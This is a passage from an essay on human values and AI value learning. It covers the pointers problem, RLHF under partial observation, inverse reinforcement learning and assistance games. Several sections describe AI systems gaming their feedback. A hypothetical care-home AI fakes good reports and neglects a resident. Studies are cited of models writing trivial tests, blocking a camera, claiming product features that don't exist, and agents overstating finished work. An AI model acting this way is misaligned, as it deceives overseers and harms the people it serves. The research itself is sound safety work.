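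Byrnes and Wentworth both distinguish describing the world from evaluating it. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz doubts that the distinction is so clean in people. Her 2024 paper, *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy, and her feelings match her new beliefs. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat a different meal.

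Aronowitz argues that Masha still values part of her former life, because some of a person's values lie in how they divide up the possibilities. The alternative, which Aronowitz illustrates with robots in a hedge maze, is that these divisions only reflect values that exist elsewhere. A designer first decides what will earn a robot reward, then chooses its divisions by weighing how good the resulting plans are against how much computation they take. A robot that trims hedges needs to represent their height, while one that only has to escape can use a flat map. An observer could guess each robot's goal from its divisions, but the divisions only reflect what the reward already made valuable.

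People's divisions have other sources. In a 2018 study by Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when a moving figure changed direction, which is where French tends to use a new verb. Masha's divisions come from her past. Aronowitz concludes that such divisions are part of valuing, because they affect choices and carry information about value that a person's present rewards don't supply.

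The argument applies only to agents with limited computing power. Jeffrey's ideal agent gets the same answer however it divides the possibilities. A real person can't consider every division, and replacing the divisions they already use whenever their values change would take a lot of effort and be risky.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The language study shows that people divide events differently for reasons unrelated to their current goals, but a French speaker doesn't seem to value changes of direction. Aronowitz found no experiments on whether past values survive in present divisions, and relies instead on the general finding that memories can be slow to update. Masha's question might just be a habit, and if she would be glad to lose it, it is hard to see why we should call it a value.

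Aronowitz replies that the label has consequences. Hamza says he cares about birds, but when he buys windows he compares single and double glazing, although he knows that the coating matters more to birds. The usual view is that he should change how he compares windows, but Aronowitz thinks he is ambivalent and could resolve this by caring less about birds instead. The usual view seems better for Hamza, who would probably be annoyed with himself if someone pointed out the coating. Aronowitz's view is more persuasive for someone who, on reflection, isn't sure whether to change what they care about or how they compare options.

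### Many values and no utility function

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner reject the single utility function. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, they see values as "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When a friend's smile triggers reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time this produces a friendship shard, which affects decisions when friends are around or come to mind. Other shards may favour the opposite choice, and what the person does depends on which shards the situation activates.

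On this view, reward changes values instead of providing evidence about them. Ruth's winter in Whitby would have weakened one of her shards, and she needn't have been wrong about anything beforehand. In the 2025 discussion, Wentworth distinguished his account from the general idea that reinforcement simply changes people's values. He expects "I thought I valued this, but I didn't" to be the usual case and "I used to value this" to be the exception. He added that asking people probably wouldn't settle the question, because few keep track of the difference.

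A defender of utility functions could also add the context to the inputs, so that Ruth's utility depends on where she is and whom she is with, but this can make the theory empty. Byrnes cites Rohin Shah's point that an agent with preferences over whole histories of the universe could behave in any way and still count as maximizing utility.

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* compares shard theory with research on learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, in which people and animals come to respond to cues that have accompanied rewards. In one experiment, people searched for coloured circles, and the colours that had earned them money later captured their attention. But conscious plans can interrupt conditioned responses, as when a dieter reaches for juice and then chooses water. Shard theorists can explain this with a competing shard for health. They have more trouble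 explaining why people get many of their long-term aims from what others say and do, often before receiving any reward themselves.

### What is left of the latent variables

These views differ less about the objects of people's values than about the valuing itself.

| View | Are the objects of values latent variables? | Can people be wrong about their own values? | Is there one utility function, separate from the world model? |
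|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth and Lorell | Yes | Yes, because they infer them from reward | Yes, if one consistent valuation describes the signals well |
| De Font-Reaulx | They can be | Yes, perhaps for a lifetime | There is one unchanging aim, basic value |
| Byrnes | Yes | Yes, because their model of the value function can be inaccurate | There is a separate value function, but it keeps changing |
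| Aronowitz | They can be | Yes, because they may overlook values in how they divide possibilities | No, because the divisions are part of valuing |
| Pope and Turner | Often | They can mispredict what they will want in a new context | No, there are many influences |

Byrnes himself has described the value function as a function of latent variables in the world model, so locating that function in the striatum doesn't affect Wentworth's main claim. Shards can also take latent variables as inputs, and since a person has many shards, losing one object, such as ghosts, from the world model could leave most of their values intact. The exceptions are responses to simple cues, as when someone reaches for a juice carton because of its colour, without representing any latent variable.

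The claim that people's own values are latent variables has less support. It depends on reward signals having a pattern that nobody has yet measured, and Byrnes can explain much of the same behaviour without it. Aronowitz's argument raises a different problem for restating a person's values in terms of another world model. If some of Masha's values lie in her distinction between meat and dairy, a model that divides food only by nutrients would leave those values out, even if it predicted every meal correctly.

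## What goes wrong when an AI serves a person's estimates?

An AI could try to learn what people value by showing them outcomes and asking which they prefer. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. Most of the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks this world level with a similar one that has no genocide, even though they much prefer a world without genocide. When a picture occasionally includes a news broadcast about mass graves, the person ranks that world low. The AI could conclude that people want mass graves kept off the news. If it acted on this, it would suppress reports of killings and do nothing to prevent the killings themselves.

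The person answered honestly. But each answer gave only an estimate of how good a world was, and the AI took the estimate as its goal. Let O stand for everything the person will see, and let û(O) be the expected utility that the person will arrive at after seeing it. The AI could choose its action a to maximize either of these:

E[u(X) | do(a)]

E[û(O) | do(a)]

Both expectations use the AI's own beliefs about what its action will cause, but u(X) is high if things are good by the person's standards, while û(O) is high if the person will believe that they are. Often the same action is best for both, since making things go well is one way to convince people that they are going well. The best actions differ when the AI has an easier way to convince them.

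### A care home with excellent reports

Suppose an AI manages the care home where Arthur lives, and his family abroad rely on its weekly reports. With honest care, Arthur is happy in 80% of weeks. The AI writes a favorable report in 95% of the weeks when he is happy and in 20% of the weeks when he isn't.

In a typical 100 weeks, Arthur is happy and gets a good report in 76, and is unhappy but gets a good report in 4. He is happy but gets a bad report in 4, and is unhappy and gets a bad report in 16. So after a good report the family should be 76/80, or 95%, confident that he is happy, and after a bad one 4/20, or 20%. Their average estimate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is how often he is happy. The two always match if the family reasons correctly and has accurate beliefs about the home.

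Now suppose the AI's goal is to make the family's estimate as high as possible. It can write a good report every week, whatever state Arthur is in. The family still thinks the reports are honest, so its estimate stays at 95%. Arthur's care no longer affects the reports, so the AI moves his carers to other work, and he is happy in only 40% of weeks.

The AI doesn't need to plan any of this. If it varied its reports and staffing at random and kept whatever the family rated highly, it could arrive at the same behavior without representing the family's beliefs.

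This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A good report was evidence of happiness because it was 4.75 times as likely in a happy week as in an unhappy one. Once the AI writes good reports every week, they are equally likely in both and carry no information about happiness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in statistical terms: a system that maximizes a learned estimate of utility may drift towards responses for which the estimate is high but the unobserved utility is not.

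The problem also resembles wireheading, as when Everitt and Hutter's chess program altered its own sensor to report a win. The care home's AI corrupts the evidence that reaches the people who judge it, rather than its own sensors.

### Judging actions instead of results

Wentworth considers a fairly standard remedy, in which the AI describes the actions it could take and asks people to rank them. Suppose the AI asks Arthur's family whether it should move his carers and write good reports regardless. The family would use its own world model to predict what would happen to Arthur, arrive at about 0.4, compared with 0.8 for honest care, and refuse. The false reports can't mislead the family because the AI hasn't written them yet. The AI is now maximizing the family's present expectation of u(X) given the action, instead of the family's later estimate.

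This would work if people could compute everything that followed from an action, had accurate world models and knew where the action fitted into them. It fails if any of these conditions isn't met. The AI's real plan might consist of thousands of small changes to rotas, medicines and menus, and nobody in the family could work out their combined effect on Arthur. Or the family might think that quiet residents are contented, and approve a sedative that leaves him quiet and miserable. Or the action might not fit into the family's model at all, as in Wentworth's example of a premodern person who has to judge genetic engineering.

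Inaccuracy is hard to define here. We usually call a model accurate if it predicts observations well, but the family's belief about quiet residents might never lead to a wrong prediction about anything the family will see. To call the belief inaccurate, we have to compare the family's variable for Arthur's happiness with something outside the family's model. The pointers problem is the problem of specifying what that something is.

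Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of this remedy in *MONA* (2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later, so a system can learn to tamper with the evidence early and collect the rewards afterwards. MONA gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and for how useful it looks to an overseer.

In one experiment, an agent in a simple grid world earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. An agent that considered distant rewards learned to block the camera's view, which let it push in two blocks and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent didn't learn this. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The researchers rewarded it for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and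 then for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, it got a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

MONA has limits similar to those Wentworth described. It can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers. The AI can still gain by making an action sound better to the overseer than it is. When the researchers calculated approval from what happened after the action, the AI cheated again. And an overseer can't approve of a good plan that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder.

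### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two outputs from the model, and the developers fit a reward model to predict these choices. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF leads to if the people can't see everything the AI did.

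Let s be the full sequence of states that occurred, O(s) what the evaluator saw of it, and G(s) its total value by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator has beliefs B(s′ | O(s)) about which sequence s′ really took place. So the value that s appears to have is a weighted average:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over all s′

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators usually choose the sequence with the higher G_obs, and do so more reliably when the gap is larger. With unlimited comparisons, and if a given sequence always produces the same observations, RLHF then learns G_obs instead of G (apart from an added constant, which doesn't affect choices). RLHF trains the AI towards the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average G_obs, called J_obs. The evaluator wants the policy with the highest average G, called J. In Arthur's case, false reports raise J_obs from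 0.8 to 0.95 and lower J from 0.8 to 0.4.

They define two failures by comparing a policy with a truly optimal one:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the evaluator overestimates the results by more on average, and J_obs is higher.
- *Overjustification* means that the evaluator underestimates the results by less on average, and J is lower.

They proved that if RLHF's preferred policy isn't truly optimal, it must show at least one of these failures. For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J. The policy that RLHF prefers has at least as high a J_obs as the optimal policy and a lower J, so this difference must be larger. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation than the optimal policy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, express this as an inequality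 in which the extra error in the bad policy's favour must be at least as large as the true loss. For Arthur, the extra error is 0.55 and the loss is 0.4.

The false reports are an example of deceptive inflation. Average overestimation rises from 0.07 to 0.57, because Arthur is now unhappy in 60% of weeks, and in each of those weeks the family is 95% sure that he is happy.

Overjustification is easier to see with a suspicious family that is only 60% confident Arthur is happy after a good report and 20% confident after a bad one. Honest care then has a J_obs of only 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. Suppose the AI has carers film Arthur all day. The films leave no doubt about how he is, but they take time away from his care, and he is happy in only 70% of weeks instead of 80%. J_obs rises to 0.7, so RLHF would favour the filming even though it leaves Arthur worse off.

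In Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI installs software for an evaluator who sees only a log. The AI can suppress error messages, so an evaluator who sees none has to guess whether the AI skipped the installation or hid a failure. In simulations, the AI hid failures only when the evaluator's suspicion was below a threshold, which was exactly the one the theory predicted.

If the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows the AI's policy, J_obs equals J. A family that knew how the home ran would put Arthur's chance of being happy at 0.4 however good the report, so the AI would gain nothing by writing false reports. The failure therefore requires the family's beliefs about the AI to stay the same while its behaviour changes. Lang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect evaluators to know the exact policy, and training makes this harder because it keeps changing the policy.

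Developers might instead correct for the evaluator's limited view. Suppose the family values a happy week at h and an unhappy week at n. The family then values a week with a good report at 0.95h + 0.05n and a week with a bad report at 0.2h + 0.8n, a difference of 0.75(h − n). Developers who knew the family's beliefs could divide this difference by 0.75 to recover h − n, and then train the AI on Arthur's actual happiness, if the AI could observe it.

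This doesn't always work. Suppose that some of Arthur's seemingly happy weeks are weeks of sedation, that the reports never distinguish the two, and that the family thinks one in ten of these weeks is sedation, whatever the report. The family's choices then depend only on 0.9 times the value of ordinary happiness plus 0.1 times the value of sedation. Values of 1 for happiness and 0 for sedation fit those choices, but so do 0 for happiness and 9 for sedation. An AI that settled on the second pair would sedate Arthur every week.

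Lang and colleagues' general condition rules out such cases. Feedback determines G, up to a constant, only if every change to the rewards for individual states that alters G also changes the average reward under the evaluator's beliefs after at least one possible observation. Adding 9 to sedation and subtracting 1 from ordinary happiness violates this condition, because it alters G but leaves the average the same after every observation. If the condition holds, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about G.

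In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the optimal policy. A version that took the evaluator's view into account found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. Outside a simulation, developers would rarely know the evaluator's beliefs so exactly, and people don't have beliefs about whole sequences of states. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator and the AI describe the world with the same states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes a more modest suggestion for cases where something simply blocks the evaluator's view: train the reward model only on what the evaluator saw. Otherwise, the model may reward or penalize events that the evaluator knew nothing about.

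### Evidence from trained models

The theorem describes ideal training with unlimited data, but experiments suggest that ordinary training can produce similar failures. According to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), RLHF raised the rate at which people misjudged a model's answers from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated shop where a chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer had to ask about them. The customer's utility was 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and −1 for buying a product without the feature they needed. The researchers trained small language models on ratings given at the end of the conversation, with a larger model playing the customer. As training continued, the chatbot learned to claim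 features that the products didn't have, and customers' satisfaction rose while their utility fell below zero.

They then compared two chatbots in a study with 200 people. One had learned from immediate ratings, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
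|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the truth | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots and slightly preferred the worse one. Farquhar and colleagues think it safer for advanced AI to learn from an overseer's foresight, because an AI that learns from outcomes can learn to manipulate them. Liang and colleagues partly avoid this by simulating the outcome separately from the chatbot's answer. But hindsight helps only with things people eventually find out, such as whether a television has the right resolution. It can't help Arthur's family if they never learn how he felt.

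*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by members of the same group, controlled what the chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, RLHF raised the rate at which it claimed the product had the feature from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the chatbot knew that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to measure how likely the model thought its claims were to be true. These probabilities changed much less than the claims did, which suggests that the model had mostly stopped reporting what it knew, rather than become confused about the products.

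These experiments compare a model before and after training, so they are good evidence that the training caused the change. They are weaker evidence about current products, because the models were small and learned a narrow task from simulated customers. Developers of deployed chatbots have had related problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes reward models that predicted when users would click a thumbs-up button. Users tended to click it at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and tended not to click it after clarifying questions, so the reward models favoured flattery and long answers. The developers decided not to train directly on these predictions. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) describes a finding by Williams and colleagues that a model trained on user feedback learned to target susceptible users when it could identify them. The paper's own experiments produced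 a similar pattern.

AI agents that work alone for long periods put their users in the position of Arthur's family. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files that easily fitted within what each model could read at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

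The same thing happens in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' records and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated how well the task had gone.

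Neither study shows that agents overstate their work because training rewarded them for it. The agents might instead lose track of what they have done. But Yang and colleagues cite a case in which training does seem responsible. A model that learned to simulate the results of an agent's actions began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

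Yang and colleagues also built a detector that checks an agent's report against its records. It was much more accurate than simply asking an AI model to look for false claims. This approach suits programming because the agent's tools record nearly everything it does, but there is no such record of how Arthur feels.

### Is there anything beyond the estimates?

People act only on their estimates. Arthur's family, for example, decides whether to move him based on how happy they think he is. Wentworth accepts that behaviour depends only on estimates, and says it isn't clear that a "true" utility exists. A sceptic could conclude that an AI has nothing to serve except estimates, and that we need to explain what has gone wrong if nobody ever discovers the neglect.

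Part of the answer doesn't require a true utility, because someone who acts only on estimates can still object to an AI that manipulates their later ones. When the AI offers to write false reports, the family can predict that it would later be 95% confident, but it still refuses because its present estimate for that plan is 0.4. People turn down Nozick's machine for a similar reason. The family might also pay for a surprise inspection because it wants Arthur to be happy and could move him if the news was bad. If it only wanted to feel confident, it would have no reason to pay, since an inspection won't raise its estimate on average.

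The sedative case is harder to fault because the family's earlier and later estimates agree. The family approves the sedative in advance and believes afterwards that Arthur is content. To say that something has gone wrong, we need a standard that doesn't depend on what the family happens to believe. One candidate is the estimate the family would reach with more information. This helps if more information would settle the matter, but for many latent variables even unlimited observations might not.

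A simpler defence in Arthur's case is that he is miserable whether or not anyone has estimated it, and he is the person the family cares about. This seems right, but it assumes that the family's variable for his happiness refers to what Arthur feels, not to the quietness by which they judge it. *The Pointers Problem* concedes a similar assumption in its hidden genocide example, which makes sense only if there is a real value for the estimate to differ from. The family's behaviour can't determine the real value of Arthur's happiness, because they would act exactly the same if he were content.

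## What do methods that learn values from behaviour assume?

An AI could learn what people value from their ratings, or it could instead watch what they do and infer what they want. The naive utility calculus describes people making similar inferences about each other.

### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studied the case in which the behaviour is optimal.

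They described the person's situation as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states S, a set of actions, and the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. Reward attaches to states. The value V(s) of a state is the total reward that the person can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for the person's action a₁ to be optimal in state s. For every alternative action a,

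Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over all next states s′

Suppose Ruth sets out for the library rather than the park, and roadworks give her a 10% chance of ending up at the other place whichever she chooses. Then 0.9V(library) + 0.1V(park) must be at least 0.1V(library) + 0.9V(park), which simplifies to V(library) ≥ V(park). Values of 1 and 0 satisfy this, as do values of 100 and 99 and a reward function that is zero everywhere. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward function that fitted the behaviour and had other desirable properties, such as separating good policies clearly from bad ones.

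Many later methods allow for mistakes by assuming that people are noisily rational. The probability that a person takes an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is 1, a person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action as one worth a point less.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in using IRL to build a helpful robot. A robot that adopted the reward function of someone who wants coffee would want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have some. IRL also assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone, but someone training a robot might do better to slow down and show it where the spare coffee is.

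They proposed a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows the reward function. Its definition has these parts:

- S, the set of states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the person and the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which depends on a number or set of numbers θ that only the person knows
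- P₀, the probabilities of the starting state and of θ
- γ, which makes later rewards count for less

At each step, both players observe the current state and choose their actions.

In one example, the person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot can then make 90 of either or 50 of both. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.55. Someone acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.1. A robot that began with no idea of θ would respond with 90 paperclips, worth 49.5. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the two are almost equally valuable and make 50 of both, worth 50. The person gives up 0.1 on their own items to gain 0.5 on the robot's. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither behaviour has to be programmed.

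### One set of states for everyone

The single S in that list is the set of situations that the person recognizes and responds to, that the robot predicts and plans with, and that reward attaches to. Using the same set for all three is the shared-state assumption. All of the robot's uncertainty about the person's values is in θ, so the robot can be unsure whether someone prefers staples to paperclips, but not whether they divide the world into staples and paperclips.

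A defender could make S detailed enough to include every distinction Ruth might draw. Her reward would then be a function of S, if her variables depended on nothing else. But in the game, Ruth also observes the state and chooses in response to it. She could do neither if the states were arrangements of particles, and the robot would misread her choices as those of someone who knew where every particle was.

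The game also makes two other assumptions, which can fail separately. Suppose an AI runs the heating in Ruth's house and learns from how she uses the thermostat. She comes in on a cold evening and sets it to 28 degrees.

- *Same states.* Ruth may want the house to be cosy, while the AI's states contain only temperatures and noise levels.
- *Same beliefs about how states change.* Ruth may want 20 degrees and believe that a higher setting warms the house faster. An AI that assumes she understands thermostats will conclude that she wants 28.
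- *Same observations.* The AI's sensors may show that the living room is already warm, while Ruth can see only a faulty display in the hall.

Later versions of the game don't always relax these assumptions. For example, *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) keeps a single set of states and assumes that both players know the transition probabilities.

### When the person and the AI see different things

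*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) models a person and an assistant who receive separate observations but share the same states, transition probabilities and reward function. The paper asks whether an assistant that fully shared the person's goals would ever hide information. It counts an action as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the person more information.

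An assistant that knows nothing the person doesn't know never needs to interfere with what the person sees. Suppose it tries to install a program on a computer with error messages turned off, and the installation has a 50% chance of success. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the program is there and −2 if it isn't. With the messages off, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns the messages on first, the person runs the experiment only when the installation succeeds, and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures, whereas RLHF can reward an AI for hiding them.

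The best policy can be different if the assistant knows something it can't say. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work. Its best action is to remove the ones that won't. Removing an item counts as interference, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues proved that if we judge interference by what such a person learns under the whole policy, at least one optimal solution involves no interference.

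That proof requires the person to play their part perfectly. An assistant may also do better by withholding information from someone who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the better setting, and a long manual also gives its value. After reading the summary, a noisily rational person with β = 1 expects 4 from the better setting and picks it 98% of the time, for an average value of 3.93. With the manual, they pick it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average value of 3.86. This result depends on a crude model of error, in which people often choose wrongly just because little is at stake. Still, withholding information isn't enough to show that an assistant has bad goals.

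As in Arthur's case, interference doesn't mislead a person who knows the assistant's policy. But the person's beliefs are still about which member of S is the actual state, so the game can represent Ruth's faulty display but not her thinking in concepts that S leaves out.

### When the person expects different things to happen

Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she thinks all the buildings are locked, so she buys fast food. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show how an observer who ignores a person's simplified view of a task can get their values wrong.

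Standard IRL calculates how probable each reward function R is, given the path ζ that the person took. Rane and colleagues' joint method also considers what the person thinks their actions will do, which they write as T̃:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

The comparison used simulated walks through three small grids. Each grid had a pink goal, a yellow goal and some blue blocks, with light blue notches that a walker could pass through. Some walkers knew about the notches and others treated every block as solid. Walkers who didn't know about the notches couldn't reach the pink goal in two of the grids, so those who preferred pink went to yellow twice and pink once. The standard method inferred with high confidence that these walkers preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that they preferred pink. Both methods did about equally well when the walkers knew about the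 notches.

The researchers also showed the walks to 100 people. In the difficult case, 70% correctly said that the walker preferred pink, and at least 98% were right in each of the other three cases. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The 70% result is better evidence that people allow for what others fail to notice, although the instructions had told participants that some walkers might overlook the notches.

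Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much an AI's performance could suffer if it ignored the person's view:

γ|R|max / (1 − γ)² × the largest difference between T and T̃

If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the limit is 90 times the difference. Believing that an open door is locked counts as a difference of 2, which gives a limit of 180. But no two policies can differ by more than 20 in this setting, so the limit is uninformative in a case like Alice's. The useful evidence comes from the simulation, which used only two possible views, both known to the researchers in advance. They acknowledge that real people could simplify a task in far more ways.

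The paper is about concepts, but its mathematics changes only the transition probabilities. Alice and the observer have maps with the same squares, and she is mistaken about which ones she can enter. The method can represent someone who misses a distinction that the AI makes, such as between a pavement and a bike lane, by assuming that the person expects the same things to happen on both, but it can't represent someone who makes a distinction that the AI lacks, as Ruth does when she thinks about cosiness.

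### When the person thinks in different terms

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, attaches reward to the person's own concepts. Let ξ be a trajectory, a full sequence of states and actions in the AI's environment. The person thinks in terms of features, such as cosiness. Their ontology is a function λ that gives the strength of each feature ω in each trajectory. R(ω) is how much the person likes that feature, and the trajectory's value is

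G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω), summed over all features ω

A person who receives an observation o may be wrong about what happened. If ε(o, ω) is how strongly they believe each feature to be present, their feedback is

G_O(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω)

The AI's task is to recover G from G_O. In one example, a child rates four stories. The first has one unit of rule-breaking and one of moral lessons, and the child rates it −3. The second has one unit of non-linear storytelling and one of moral lessons, and is rated 1. The third has one unit of scariness and one of moral lessons, and is rated 0. The fourth has three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons, and is rated 4. Only one set of preferences fits these ratings: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The AI can now predict how much the child will like a new story.

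This fails if the evidence never separates the features. Suppose a reviewer rates programs without noticing any of their security flaws. The ratings are equally consistent with a reviewer who loves security flaws and one who hates them. Adding a program with a security flaw that the reviewer notices solves the problem, even if the reviewer still misses the others.

Lang and Forré proved more generally that feedback determines G if the real feature strengths of every trajectory are a weighted sum of the strengths the person believes are present in various observations. The weights can be negative. The person can be wrong about particular observations, as long as the AI knows λ and ε.

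Nobody could write down λ and ε for a real person, so Lang and Forré also asked when an AI could use its own features instead. Two conditions are enough. First, a linear translation must exist, meaning that each of the person's features is a weighted sum of the AI's. Second, the same weights must turn the AI's model of the person's beliefs, stated in the AI's features, into beliefs about the person's own features. If the AI's model also leaves no ambiguity, the AI can recover G without knowing exactly which features the person uses.

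Suppose that cosiness is 0.6 times warmth plus 0.4 times quietness. An AI with features for warmth and quietness can represent cosiness if Ruth's beliefs about it combine her beliefs about warmth and quietness in the same way. If a room is cosy only when it is both warm and quiet, no weighted sum of the two features can represent cosiness, and the AI needs a separate feature for the combination. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest taking the features from large AI models, because other researchers have used linear maps to extract recognizable concepts from the internal activity of language models.

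This formalism weakens the shared-state assumption but doesn't remove it. Ruth no longer has to think in the AI's states, but each trajectory of those states must still determine how cosy her house is. The function λ specifies what in the AI's world corresponds to a variable in Ruth's, which is the correspondence Wentworth wanted someone to explain. Lang and Forré point out that we could always use a single feature called "goodness". The formulas would still hold, but to know λ we would already have to know the person's values.

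### Why behaviour doesn't settle the matter

Even an AI that shared Ruth's states, beliefs and observations, and had unlimited computing power, couldn't infer all her values from her behaviour. When she decides whether to write to Joan, the terms in her utility function for everyone else cancel, so the AI can't learn about those terms from her choice. If nothing she does ever affects a street in Lagos, she may behave the same way whether she wishes its residents well, wishes them ill or doesn't care. The AI could ask her, but it couldn't ask about everything, and it would need further assumptions about how her answers relate to her values.

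The values that do affect behaviour are also uncertain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's skills, biases and errors. They assume that the AI already knows the person's policy and environment perfectly, so that watching for longer would teach it nothing. Every possible reward function still fits, because some planner turns it into exactly that policy. All of these accounts could fit Ruth's letters, for instance:

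- She wants Joan to be happy and is fairly good at choosing what to do about it.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever she wants.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants Joan to be unhappy and consistently chooses actions that have the opposite effect.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. The accounts in which Ruth wants nothing, or wants only to do what she does, are among the simplest, because they add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. The account in which she wants Joan to be unhappy is about as simple as the one in which she wants Joan to be happy, because it just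 reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back.

These proofs apply to any programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, but did not prove, that the account most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, since it must specify how strong each of a person's biases is. Even if this conjecture is false, the reversed reward function is worrying, because an AI that relied on simplicity alone would have no good reason to help Ruth instead of thwarting her.

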